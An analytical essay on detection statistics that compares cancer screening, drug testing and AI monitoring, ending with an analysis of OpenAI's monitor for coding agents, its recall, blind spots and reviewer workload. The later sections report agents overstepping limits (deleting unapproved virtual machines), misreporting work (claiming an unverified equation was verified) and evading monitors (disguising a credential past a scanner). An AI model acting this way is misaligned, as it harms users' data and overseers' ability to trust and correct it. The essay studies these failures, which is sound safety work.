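Spectrum bias arises when the cases used to evaluate a test are easier or harder than those seen in practice. Suppose a test catches 95% of obvious cancers and 40% of subtle ones. If 90% of the cancers in the evaluation are obvious, measured recall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. If only 40% of the cancers in the screened population are obvious, recall there is 62%.

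*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions of software that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the newer version gave the top score to 44.5% and the older version to 45.0%. A developer who tested the software only on cancers that radiologists had already found would have reported clear progress, even though the new version was no better at spotting the ones they had not found. Some of those were probably invisible at the time, so no software could have reached 100%.

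### Overdiagnosis

Every cancer found counts as a success in recall and precision. But some cancers grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else before having symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm because a biopsy confirms that the cancer is real. The patient may then have surgery or radiotherapy for a disease that would never have caused harm.

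The best-known case is prostate cancer screening, which usually measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. A high level can be a sign of cancer. The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) began in 1993 and randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 either to a group invited for repeated PSA tests or to a control group that was not invited. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* reports that 28% of the screened men had at least one positive test and that 24% of the resulting biopsies found cancer. Because the biopsies followed positive tests, these figures help estimate the test's precision but can't be used to estimate its recall.

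Roobol, de Vos and colleagues published the final results in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* in October 2025. After a median follow-up of 23 years, they found that 13% fewer men died of prostate cancer in the screening group, a fall of 0.22 percentage points.

| Follow-up | Men invited per death averted | Extra diagnoses per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 628 | 18 |
| 23 years | 456 (95% interval 306 to 943) | 12 (95% interval 8 to 26) |

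The last column counts only diagnoses beyond those in the control group. Screening led to 27 extra diagnoses per 1,000 men invited, or about 12 per 456 men. In total, about 14% of the screening group, or 64 of every 456 men, were diagnosed with prostate cancer. The ratio improved between 16 and 23 years mainly because screening had averted more deaths by then. The number of extra diagnoses per man hardly changed.

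### Why trials count deaths

A trial that counted only detections could not distinguish a useful screening programme from a harmful one. Even if all 27 extra cancers per 1,000 men had been harmless, the screening group would have had more detections than the control group, and each would have been a correct diagnosis.

Survival after diagnosis is no better as a measure. Suppose that 100 men have dangerous cancers and 50 of them die within ten years of diagnosis, so ten-year survival is 50%. Screening then finds another 100 men with harmless cancers, all of whom live for ten years. Survival rises to 75%, although the same 50 men have died. Early diagnosis can also raise survival without prolonging anyone's life. A man who would have learned of his cancer at 72 and died at 75 survives for three years after diagnosis. If a test finds the cancer at 65 and he still dies at 75, he survives for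 ten years after diagnosis but lives no longer.

Comparing death rates between two randomly assigned groups avoids both errors, because harmless findings and earlier diagnosis do not change death rates. But such a trial has to be large and long. ERSPC took more than two decades to measure a benefit of about 160 fewer deaths among 72,888 men invited for screening.

Sceptics would count deaths from all causes. Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* notes that overall mortality was the same in both groups and concludes that finding prostate cancer does not prolong life. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because about 49% of the men in each group died of other causes. With so many deaths, chance alone can produce a difference of half a percentage point between the groups, so the trial could not reliably detect a true benefit of 0.22 points in overall mortality. The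 sceptics' claim that the benefit is small for any one man is better supported, since for at least 455 of every 456 men invited to screening, the invitation did not prevent a death from prostate cancer.

### How common is overdiagnosis?

Once doctors have treated a cancer, they can't know what it would have done if left alone, so they can't tell whether that patient was overdiagnosed. Researchers have to estimate the number of overdiagnosed patients from differences between groups, and they disagree about the result.

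Those who think overdiagnosis is common can cite Monique Roobol, the leader of the ERSPC trial. Scheerders, in *Screening reduces prostate cancer mortality, even after more than twenty years*, quotes her as saying that at least half of the extra cancers would most likely never have caused symptoms. By that estimate, at least 6 men were overdiagnosed for each death averted. Sensible Medicine adds that screening was twice as likely to find low-risk cancers, and that older autopsy studies found prostate cancer in a very high percentage of elderly men who had died of other causes without knowing they had it.

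Supporters of screening argue that the trial's methods are out of date. ecancer's *Long-term European study confirms PSA screening saves lives* (2025) quotes specialists who expect less overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment today, because doctors can use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to decide who needs a biopsy. Doctors now also monitor many low-grade cancers instead of treating them, which reduces the harm from overdiagnosis but not its frequency. The trial's investigators, in a passage quoted by Universimed, still say that the risks of overdiagnosis and unnecessary interventions "remain considerable".

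Breast screening may lead to much less overdiagnosis. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports on a study of more than 57,000 women in the British programme. The study estimated that 3.7% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed, or about 3 for every 1,000 women.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In ERSPC, a critic could get 19% by counting all 27 extra diagnoses per 1,000 men as overdiagnosis and dividing by the 140 or so men per 1,000 who were diagnosed. A supporter could get 1.4% by counting only half of them and dividing by all the men invited. Short studies also overestimate overdiagnosis, because soon after a screening round the extra diagnoses include dangerous cancers that men in the control group have but do not yet know about.

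### MASAI: testing whether AI triage misses more cancers

European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it worked:

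1. A computer assigned each of about 106,000 women at random to AI-supported or standard screening after her mammogram.
2. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored the mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score.
3. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
4. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after reading the image themselves.
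5. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which the researchers could count only after two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines the two reports, with the numbers of interval cancers taken from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

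| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Precision | 30% | 26% |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. For missed cancers, the researchers tested whether AI support was non-inferior, which they defined in advance as a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just below 20%, so AI support met the criterion. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

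Such a test has to be large because misses are rare. With 5,000 women in each group, the researchers would have expected about nine interval cancers per group. Even with nine in each group, the confidence interval for the difference would have run from 60% fewer to 150% more.

The rise in recall is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because overdiagnosis also increases recall. Overdiagnosis adds to the cancers found but not to the interval cancers. If the 76 additional cancers in the AI group had all been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 93, recall would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. This is a good reason to make interval cancers the main outcome.

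The kinds of cancer found suggest that many of the additional ones mattered. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets this pattern as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The panel may be right, but small invasive cancers can also grow slowly, and MASAI has no data on deaths.

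The trial tested two changes at once, since the AI group had fewer second readings but also received the software's marks. The marks may have helped radiologists find cancers that a second reader would otherwise have found, so triage alone might detect fewer cancers. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results do not show what would happen if nobody read those with the lowest risk scores. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

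### Tumours do not adapt to the test

A developer could copy MASAI's design for an AI monitor by randomly assigning traffic to full or reduced human review and checking samples of unflagged cases the same way in both groups. The result might not stay valid for as long as it does in medicine, where tumours don't change in response to new detection software. A screening programme's recall this year is therefore a fair guide to its recall next year, provided that the equipment, the readers and the women screened stay much the same.

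An AI model can change in response to a monitor. It may do so during a task, as when OpenAI's long-running model disguised a login credential to get it past a scanner, or through training. Suppose a monitor catches 87 of every 100 deceptive acts, and the developer trains the model until it no longer commits the kinds that the monitor catches. If the other 13 remain, deception has fallen by 87%, but the monitor's recall has fallen from 87% to zero, so it would report no deception at all.

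## Drug testing at work and in sport: confirmation, planted samples and evasion

Unlike tumours, people who face a drug test can change their behaviour to pass it. Testers also have to protect innocent people, who may lose a job or a career over a laboratory's mistake. US workplace programmes guard against false accusations by confirming every positive result with a different chemical method and by sending laboratories planted samples. Catching people who prepare for a test is much harder. At the 2011 athletics world championships, 2 of the 440 athletes tested (0.5%) were positive, while an anonymous survey of competitors estimated that 44% had doped in the previous year.

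### Two tests and a doctor

The US government requires drug tests for many federal employees and for private workers in safety-sensitive jobs, such as truck drivers and pilots. Under rules from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a urine sample goes through up to three stages:

1. A laboratory runs a cheap initial test, usually an immunoassay, in which antibodies bind to a drug or to a substance the body makes from it. If the reading is below a set cutoff, the laboratory reports a negative result and stops.
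2. If the reading reaches the cutoff, the laboratory tests the sample again by another method, usually mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. This confirmatory test has its own cutoff.
3. If the second test is positive too, a doctor called a medical review officer contacts the worker and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a prescription.

HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2026) gives the current cutoffs. These are some of them, in nanograms per millilitre of urine:

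| Substance | Initial cutoff | Confirmatory cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana metabolite | 50 | 15 |
| Cocaine metabolite | 150 | 100 |
| Amphetamine | 500 | 250 |
| Codeine | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Morphine | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 6-acetylmorphine (a sign of heroin) | 10 | 10 |

The confirmatory cutoff for marijuana is lower because the confirmatory test measures only one compound, while the initial test measures several related ones together. The initial test uses antibodies, which also bind to molecules that resemble their target. If a laboratory's initial test responds only to the compound measured in confirmation, HHS requires the laboratory to use the cutoff of 15 for that test too.

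Quest Diagnostics (2026), one of the largest US testing laboratories, found drugs in 2.2% of federally mandated urine tests in 2025 and in 5.5% of tests on other workers. Among the federally mandated tests, the rate was 2.0% when employers picked workers at random and 12.5% when they had a specific reason to suspect drug use. These rates count laboratory results before medical review, as Quest Diagnostics' *Drug use in the American workforce* (2019) explains, so they include people with a valid prescription.

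### What a second test gains and loses

Suppose that a laboratory receives 100,000 samples, of which 2,000 contain a banned drug above the limit. The initial test flags 95% of those and 2% of the clean samples. The confirmatory test has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the initial test. (All these figures are invented.)

| | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall |
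|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the initial test | 1,900 | 1,960 | 49% | 95% |
| After the confirmatory test | 1,862 | 10 | 99.5% | 93% |

The second test clears 1,950 innocent people but also wrongly clears 38 drug users. It is affordable because the laboratory runs it on only 3,860 samples. It cannot raise recall, because the 100 drug users who initially tested negative are not tested again.

Most of the gain depends on the two tests making different mistakes. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the confirmatory test would wrongly flag 490 of the 98,000 clean samples if the laboratory ran it on all of them. If those 490 are spread at random, only about 10 are among the samples that the initial test also wrongly flagged. If the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, up to all 490 could be.

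| How the mistakes overlap | False positives left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No connection between the tests | 10 | 99.5% |
| A tenth of the initial false positives also fool the second test | 196 | 90% |
| All 490 mistakes fall on samples the initial test wrongly flagged | 490 | 79% |
| The second test repeats every mistake of the first | 1,960 | 49% |

The confirmatory test can have the same overall false-positive rate in each of the first three rows, so that rate alone does not predict precision. A laboratory would have to measure how often the confirmatory test clears samples that the initial test wrongly flagged. The same measurement is needed when one AI model reviews another's flags, and two models with similar training may well make similar mistakes. Overlap is an advantage for missed cases, because recall stays at 95% if the confirmatory test misses only drug users whom the initial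 test already missed.

Immunoassay and mass spectrometry fail for different reasons. A cold medicine may resemble amphetamine closely enough to cause a false positive on an immunoassay, but mass spectrometry can distinguish the two. However, both tests use urine from the same collection, so if a collector swaps two people's labels, both positive results will be assigned to the wrong person.

A third chemical test would not help someone with a prescription, because the drug is in the sample. The medical review officer can help, having information the laboratory lacks. Suppose that 200 of the 1,862 true positives come from people with valid prescriptions. If the employer is looking for misuse, precision drops from 99.5% to 89%. An officer who identifies 190 of the 200 raises it to 99%. In its guidelines for saliva tests, HHS (2023) requires these officers to report twice a year on the laboratory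 positives they changed to negative, which gives the government a regular count of one kind of false alarm.

### Cutoffs and poppy seeds

Poppy seeds contain traces of morphine. Until December 1998, the federal cutoff for opiates was 300 nanograms per millilitre, low enough that a person could fail after eating poppy-seed cake. HHS then raised it to 2,000, accepting that laboratories would miss some drug users in order to accuse fewer innocent people. It has since raised the confirmatory cutoff for morphine to 4,000, so a sample with 3,000 now fails the initial test but passes the confirmatory one.

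Whether to lower the cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which chemistry can't determine. Suppose the lower cutoff would catch 10 more drug users and accuse 90 more people who had eaten poppy seeds. Lowering it is worthwhile only if missing a drug user does at least nine times as much harm as accusing an innocent person. An airline might judge that to be true for pilots but not for office staff.

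The effect of the 1998 change is hard to see in overall results. Quest's positivity rate for all drugs and all workers fell from 4.8% in 1998 to 4.6% in 1999, but it had fallen by the same amount the year before. The federal panel now partly avoids the trade-off with a separate test for 6-acetylmorphine, which the body makes from heroin but not from poppy seeds. In 2025 Quest found codeine or morphine above the cutoff in 0.06% of federally mandated tests and 6-acetylmorphine in 0.006%. Finding 6-acetylmorphine gives much stronger grounds for an accusation, but it usually disappears from urine within about a day, so the test misses most people who used heroin earlier in the week.

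Cutoffs also make the positivity rate differ from the share of workers who use drugs. Laboratory instruments can detect 14 nanograms of the marijuana metabolite, and a person with that amount has almost certainly been exposed to marijuana, but the official result is negative.

### Planted samples

An employer or agency can check a laboratory by sending it blind samples, which look like workers' samples but have known contents. Some contain no drugs and others contain a measured amount. The sender can therefore check every result, negative or positive, which avoids verification bias. Blind samples also measure error rates continuously, whereas a laboratory may take unusual care when it knows it is being inspected.

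Suppose an agency sends a laboratory 3,000 blind samples in a year, of which 2,250 are clean and 750 contain drugs. The laboratory reports no drugs in any of the clean samples and misses the drugs in 15 of the others. Its recall is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 97% to 99%. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.13%. The two tests in the worked example had a combined false-positive rate of 0.01%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 30,000 clean blind samples with no errors.

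The method fails if the laboratory can recognise the planted samples, for example by an unfamiliar collection site or an unusually round concentration. It can also overestimate recall if the senders add large amounts of each drug, since real samples are often close to the cutoff. Planted samples can distort other statistics too. Quest noted in 2019 that its positivity rates include them. If they made up 1% of all samples and a quarter of them contained drugs (both invented figures), they would contribute 0.25 percentage points to a rate of about 2%.

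An AI developer could test a monitor the same way, by adding known deceptive and honest transcripts to its normal traffic. But blind samples test only what happens after a sample reaches the laboratory. If a worker hands in someone else's drug-free urine, even a perfect laboratory will report no drugs.

### Beating a workplace test

Laboratories check whether a sample looks like normal human urine. Of every 100,000 samples from workers outside the federal programme, Quest classified 15 as substituted in 2022, 110 in 2023 and 30 in 2025. The fall after 2023 could mean that fewer people were cheating or that those who cheated had found substitutes that were harder to detect. HHS has created a procedure for testing urine for natural substances that a fake might lack, but as of March 2026 it had not authorised any such test for routine use.

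A worker who knows the date of a test can also stop taking drugs beforehand. Job applicants usually know that a test is coming, while employees in a random programme do not. Maurer (2025), in *Fentanyl Showing Up More Often in Random Workplace Drug Screens*, reports that 1.13% of Quest's random tests in 2024 were positive for fentanyl, about eight times the rate in pre-employment tests. However, applicants and employees are different people, so advance notice may not explain the whole difference. The gap is also much smaller for drugs in general. In 2025, 6.1% of random tests and 5.0% of pre-employment tests outside the federal programme were positive, and in the federal programme random tests had the slightly lower rate.

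Hair is harder to substitute than urine, and it records drug use for months instead of days. Quest found drugs in 19.1% of hair tests in 2025. A Quest scientist quoted by Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, recommends hair and saliva tests, both of which Quest sells, partly because they resist tampering. Only 5.2% of Quest's saliva tests were positive, slightly below the 5.5% for urine, so tampering with urine is unlikely to explain most of the difference between urine and hair. The longer period covered by hair and differences between the employers who choose each test probably explain more of it.

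### Asking athletes without learning their answers

Athletes have more to gain from beating a test than most workers do, and often have expert help. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reported banned substances in 0.80% of the 288,865 samples that laboratories analysed in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. To find out how many athletes were doping, WADA had earlier funded an anonymous survey at the 2011 athletics world championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, by Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, reported the results years later, after a dispute over the right to publish them.

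The survey used a randomised-response method, which hides each person's answer but still allows an estimate for the group. In Daegu, 1,203 athletes (93% of those approached) completed it on a tablet. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell on the 1st to the 10th of any month, the question was whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, it was whether the athlete had knowingly used a banned substance or method in the past 12 months. The tablet recorded the "yes" or "no" and the response time, but only the athlete knew which question they had answered.

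About 67.1% of birthdays lead to the doping question, and about half of the answers to the other question should be "yes". So:

share answering "yes" = 0.671 × doping rate + 0.329 × 0.5

Rearranging gives the estimate:

doping rate = (share answering "yes" − 0.1645) / 0.671

If 45.7% of athletes answer "yes", the estimated doping rate is 43.6%, the published result for Daegu. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, except that the researchers know how common the false positives are because they created them on purpose. This method makes the estimate less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39.4% to 47.9%, about one and a half times as wide as if the same number of athletes had answered the doping question directly and honestly.

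At the Pan-Arab Games, the estimate was 57.1%, while 24 of 670 athletes, or 3.6%, failed a drug test.

### When respondents don't follow the instructions

The calculation assumes that athletes read the questions and answer the right one truthfully. Ulrich and colleagues argue that most violations of this assumption would make the estimate too low, since athletes who dope have a reason to answer "no" and those who don't have little reason to confess. Random answers would move the estimate towards 50%, but not by much. Even if a fifth of the athletes in Daegu had answered at random, the rate among the others would have been 42%.

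Automatic "yes" answers could distort the estimate more. Athletes had to press "yes" twice to start the survey, and some may have kept pressing it. If 29% of athletes had done so, a true doping rate of 10% would have produced the published 43.6%. The estimate was higher among the fastest respondents than among the rest. When the researchers removed the fastest 30%, the estimate for Daegu fell to 30–31%, which they treat as a lower bound. Removing more respondents made little difference.

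The athletes in Daegu also completed a second kind of survey. It listed five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and asked only how many were true. Answering zero or five would have revealed whether an athlete admitted to doping, so the two answers shared a button. The number of athletes who pressed that button can be used to check the responses, because the expected number is the same however many of them dope. Athletes who don't dope should press it only when all four birthday statements are false, and those who dope only when all four are true, and each case has a probability of one in 16. About 75 of the 1,203 athletes should therefore have pressed it, but 154 did.

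*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) estimated from these answers that 32% of the athletes had not followed the instructions and that 21.2% had doped (confidence interval 9.7% to 32.7%). Petróczi had also worked on the original survey. The estimate assumes that athletes who ignored the instructions chose at random among the three lowest answers. Assuming instead that they always chose the lowest answer gives an estimated doping rate of 1.3%, but fits the answers less well.

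Replying in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) suggested that many athletes had lost count because they had to add up the true statements in their heads. A model in which athletes counted each true statement about 73% of the time gives a doping rate of at least 36.7% for the same data. This model fits the Daegu answers less well than the one used by Petróczi and colleagues, but it fits the Pan-Arab Games answers better.

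The best evidence for choosing between the doping estimates is a control question about vitamins and other supplements, which the researchers asked only at the Pan-Arab Games. Other studies find that about 70% of elite athletes take supplements. The original survey method also gave 70%, the lost-count model gave 55%, and the model behind the lower doping estimates gave 8.6%. The 8.6% is hard to believe, which is a good reason to doubt the 21.2% doping estimate as well. The 43.6% estimate could still be wrong, because athletes have no reason to hide vitamin use and may answer a question about doping differently.

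### How much did the drug tests miss?

Blood samples provide evidence that does not depend on honest answers. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, analysed samples from 1,808 athletes at the same championships. They compared the distribution of a blood score with the distributions expected with and without doping, and estimated that 18% of endurance athletes had manipulated their blood. This comparison can show that a group contains dopers without identifying any of them. Endurance athletes made up 31% of the total, so their blood doping alone would mean that about 5.6% of all the athletes were doping.

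If the 440 athletes who took drug tests were typical of the championships, each estimate implies a recall for those tests:

| Basis of the estimate | Athletes doping | Expected among the 440 tested | Recall, with 2 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood scores, assuming no other doping | 5.6% | 25 | 8% |
| Second survey, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 93 | 2.1% |
| First survey, without the fastest respondents | 30% | 132 | 1.5% |
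| Second survey, lost-count model | 36.7% | 161 | 1.2% |
| First survey, all respondents | 43.6% | 192 | 1.0% |

The estimates of doping differ almost eightfold, but all of them imply that the tests missed more than nine in ten dopers. Part of the reason is that the surveys asked about a whole year, while a drug test can find only what is still in the body. The recall of the whole programme is therefore a product:

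programme recall = share of dopers with a detectable sample × laboratory recall

If athletes stopped using a drug in time to test negative, or took doses too small to detect for long, a testing programme could catch only 2% of dopers even though its laboratory found the drug in 98% of blind samples. Faiss and colleagues note that small doses are detectable only for a very short time, and that in anti-doping tests, avoiding false accusations takes priority over catching every cheat.

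When false positives are negligible, the share of positive tests is roughly prevalence times recall. WADA's 0.80% could mean that 1% of samples came from dopers and tests caught 80% of them, or that 40% did and tests caught 2%. Comparisons between countries are ambiguous in the same way. *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that 3.6% of the samples tested by India's anti-doping agency in 2024 were positive, compared with 43 of 24,214, or 0.2%, in China. Chinese athletes may dope less, or they may be better at avoiding detection. China may also test more athletes who are unlikely to dope, which would lower its rate even if doping were equally common in both countries.

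## OpenAI's monitor for coding agents: recall and the reviewers' workload

When a monitor rarely flags an AI agent, the agent may rarely misbehave, or the monitor may miss most of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) helps to distinguish these possibilities for coding agents, because it reports both how often a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour and how much of it the monitor caught in tests. The monitor flagged about one agent run in 10,000. It caught 97.6% of serious cases in a set of 21 real transcripts, but fewer than half of serious cases once the researchers had removed the relevant kind of misbehaviour from its instructions.

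### The severity scale and who reads the flags

The monitor is an AI model given a written list of the kinds of misbehaviour to look for. It reads what a coding agent thought and did, assigns any misbehaviour to a category, and grades it for severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 defined the top two levels. Severity 3 is misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, disabling a monitoring system or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Most misbehaviour is milder, such as overstating how well a task went.

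Two cases from OpenAI's internal traffic show what the monitor finds. In one, a user gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and cleared those, possibly destroying unsaved work. In the other, the agent wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

In April 2026, people at OpenAI mainly reviewed transcripts that the monitor had graded 3 or 4. If the monitor graded a serious case as 2, probably nobody would read the transcript, so recall at the severity 3 threshold matters most.

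The flag rate comes from a simulation in which OpenAI replayed past internal coding tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using a simulator in place of outside tools. The monitor rated 0.01% of each model's runs as severity 3 and none as severity 4, where a run is everything the agent does after the user's last message. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often overall, but nearly all of its misbehaviour was of low severity, such as changing code when the user had only asked a question.

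The figure of 0.01% is a flagged rate, not a true one, and rounding alone allows anything from 0.005% to 0.015%.

### Recall on staged and real transcripts

OpenAI first tested the monitor on two datasets of staged sabotage by agents. It caught 100% of the cases in OAI-repo-sabotage and 99.1% in BashArena. These results may not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI says coding agents usually misbehave because they are overeager and read the user's instructions too permissively. An agent that clears the wrong virtual machines because it thinks it is allowed to probably leaves less obvious evidence than one that sets out to cause damage.

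The 21 real transcripts are closer to what the monitor has to find. The researchers labelled all of them as severity 3 and ran the monitor on each one ten times, because its verdict can vary between runs. Its recall was 97.6%, or 205 correct verdicts out of 210. The five misses could all come from one transcript or be spread across as many as five.

Repeated readings show how consistent the monitor is on these 21 transcripts, but they do little to predict how it will do on new ones. The sample size for that prediction is 21, not 210. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the calculation behind the rule of three would put the 95% lower bound on its recall at only 86.7%. The monitor could therefore miss 13% of serious cases and still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Treating the 210 readings as independent would put the lower bound at about 94.5%, which is far too high.

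OpenAI also labelled 63 transcripts as borderline severity 3. The monitor graded 69% of these as 3 or above and 98.2% as 2 or above. The 31% graded below 3 are not clear mistakes if a careful person could reasonably have graded them 2. But any that the security team would have wanted to know about still count as misses, because they did not reach the people who review severity 3.

There were three times as many borderline transcripts as clear ones. If the same ratio holds in real traffic and every borderline case counts as serious, recall is (21 × 97.6% + 63 × 69%) / 84, or about 76%.

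### How the researchers found the transcripts

OpenAI does not say how it found the 21 transcripts, and the method could change what the 97.6% means. Suppose 35 serious cases occurred and an earlier version of the monitor flagged 21 of them. If staff read only the flagged runs, they would label those 21 as serious and never learn of the other 14. A similar monitor would then catch nearly all the labelled cases, although its true recall was 60%. The 97.6% would mostly measure how consistently the monitor flags the same runs. This is the same verification bias as in cancer screening.

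The same problem could affect the borderline set. If staff found those 63 transcripts among runs flagged at severity 2 or above, it is no surprise that the monitor graded 98.2% of them as 2 or above.

Transcripts found in some other way, such as through a user's complaint about missing files, would give a fairer estimate of recall. That estimate could still be somewhat high, because damage that users notice may also be easier for a monitor to detect.

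### Misbehaviour that the instructions do not describe

OpenAI also tested how the monitor would handle misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. The researchers labelled each example with its true category, removed that category (or nearly all detail about it) from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. They kept a general category for anything that fitted nowhere else. The monitor graded 95% of the severity 3 cases as 2 or higher, but fewer than half as 3.

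The monitor therefore usually detected a problem but rated its severity too low. Reviewers concentrating on severity 3 and 4 would probably have left more than half of such cases unread.

Simpler detectors also work better when their designers know what to look for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested linear probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Picking the single best probe for all types of deception raised the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph by 0.032, compared with 0.108 when the best probe for each type was picked with hindsight.

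The category test may overstate how well the monitor catches new kinds of failure. The researchers removed one known category at a time, and the remaining ones may have described similar behaviour. A new kind of failure may not resemble any known category.

### Missed cases

If every flag is correct, the number of missed cases follows from the number caught:

missed = caught × (1 − recall) / recall

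If the monitor flags 0.01% of runs, it catches 1,000 cases in every 10 million runs. The number it misses depends on which recall figure applies.

| Basis for recall | Recall | Missed for every 1,000 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Staged sabotage, OAI-repo-sabotage | 100% | 0 |
| Staged sabotage, BashArena | 99.1% | 9 |
| 21 real transcripts | 97.6% | 25 |
| Lower bound for a perfect score on 21 | 86.7% | 150 |
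| 63 borderline transcripts | 69% | 450 |
| Category removed from the instructions | below 50% | more than 1,000 |

Real traffic contains a mixture of clear, borderline and new kinds of cases. Suppose that of 1,000 serious cases, 600 are clear and familiar, 300 are borderline and 100 are of a new kind, for which recall is 45%. (The mixture and the 45% are invented.) The monitor would miss 14 of the clear cases, 93 of the borderline ones and 55 of the new ones, so its overall recall would be 84%. Raising recall on the clear cases from 97.6% to 100% would increase overall recall only to 85%, because they account for just 9% of the misses.

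### Reviewer hours

OpenAI discusses the monitor's recall but not its false-positive rate. As with the GPT-5 monitor, the flagged rate limits the false-positive rate to, at most, about 0.01% here. Even with so few flags, precision could be low. If serious misbehaviour occurs in one run in 100,000, at least nine in ten flags are false.

Reviewers have to read every flag, true or false. Suppose agents complete 10 million runs a day, which is the reference volume if each run contains 100 responses. Suppose also that a reviewer needs 10 minutes per flag and can read for six hours a day.

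| Cases sent to reviewers | Flags a day | Hours of reading | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, severity 3 (0.01% of runs) | 1,000 | 167 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra, severity 3 (0.063% of runs) | 6,300 | 1,050 | 175 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, severity 3 (0.135% of runs) | 13,500 | 2,250 | 375 |
| False alarms on 1% of runs | 100,000 | 16,700 | 2,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra, severity 1 and 2 (13.6% of runs) | 1.36 million | 227,000 | 38,000 |
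| False alarms on 1% of responses | 10 million | 1.67 million | 278,000 |

The flagged rates for the three models come from tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to coding agents, and OpenAI warns that outside use may differ. Long runs may take much more than 10 minutes to check. If each flag took half an hour to check, every figure in the last two columns would triple.

A large company could afford the 28 reviewers in the first row. The second and third rows come from a later version of the monitor, with 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of 6. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI graded both models on the same scale. But OpenAI cautions that severity levels are not directly comparable between its reports, so the rise from 0.01% to 0.135% does not show that it misbehaved 13 times as often. A change to the monitor's instructions can multiply the reviewers' workload even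 if the agents behave as before.

OpenAI cannot have people read everything at severity 2 and below, because that would take about 200 times as many reviewers as reading severity 3 cases alone (fifth row). It would, however, catch most of the cases that the monitor underestimates, including most of the new kinds of misbehaviour. In April, OpenAI was instead developing further automated stages to pick out severity 1 and 2 cases that looked new or unusual.

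### Detectors set to a 1% false-positive rate

Researchers often report how much a deception detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. That 1% rate is at least 100 times the false-positive rate of OpenAI's monitor at severity 3, and some detectors catch little even at 1%.

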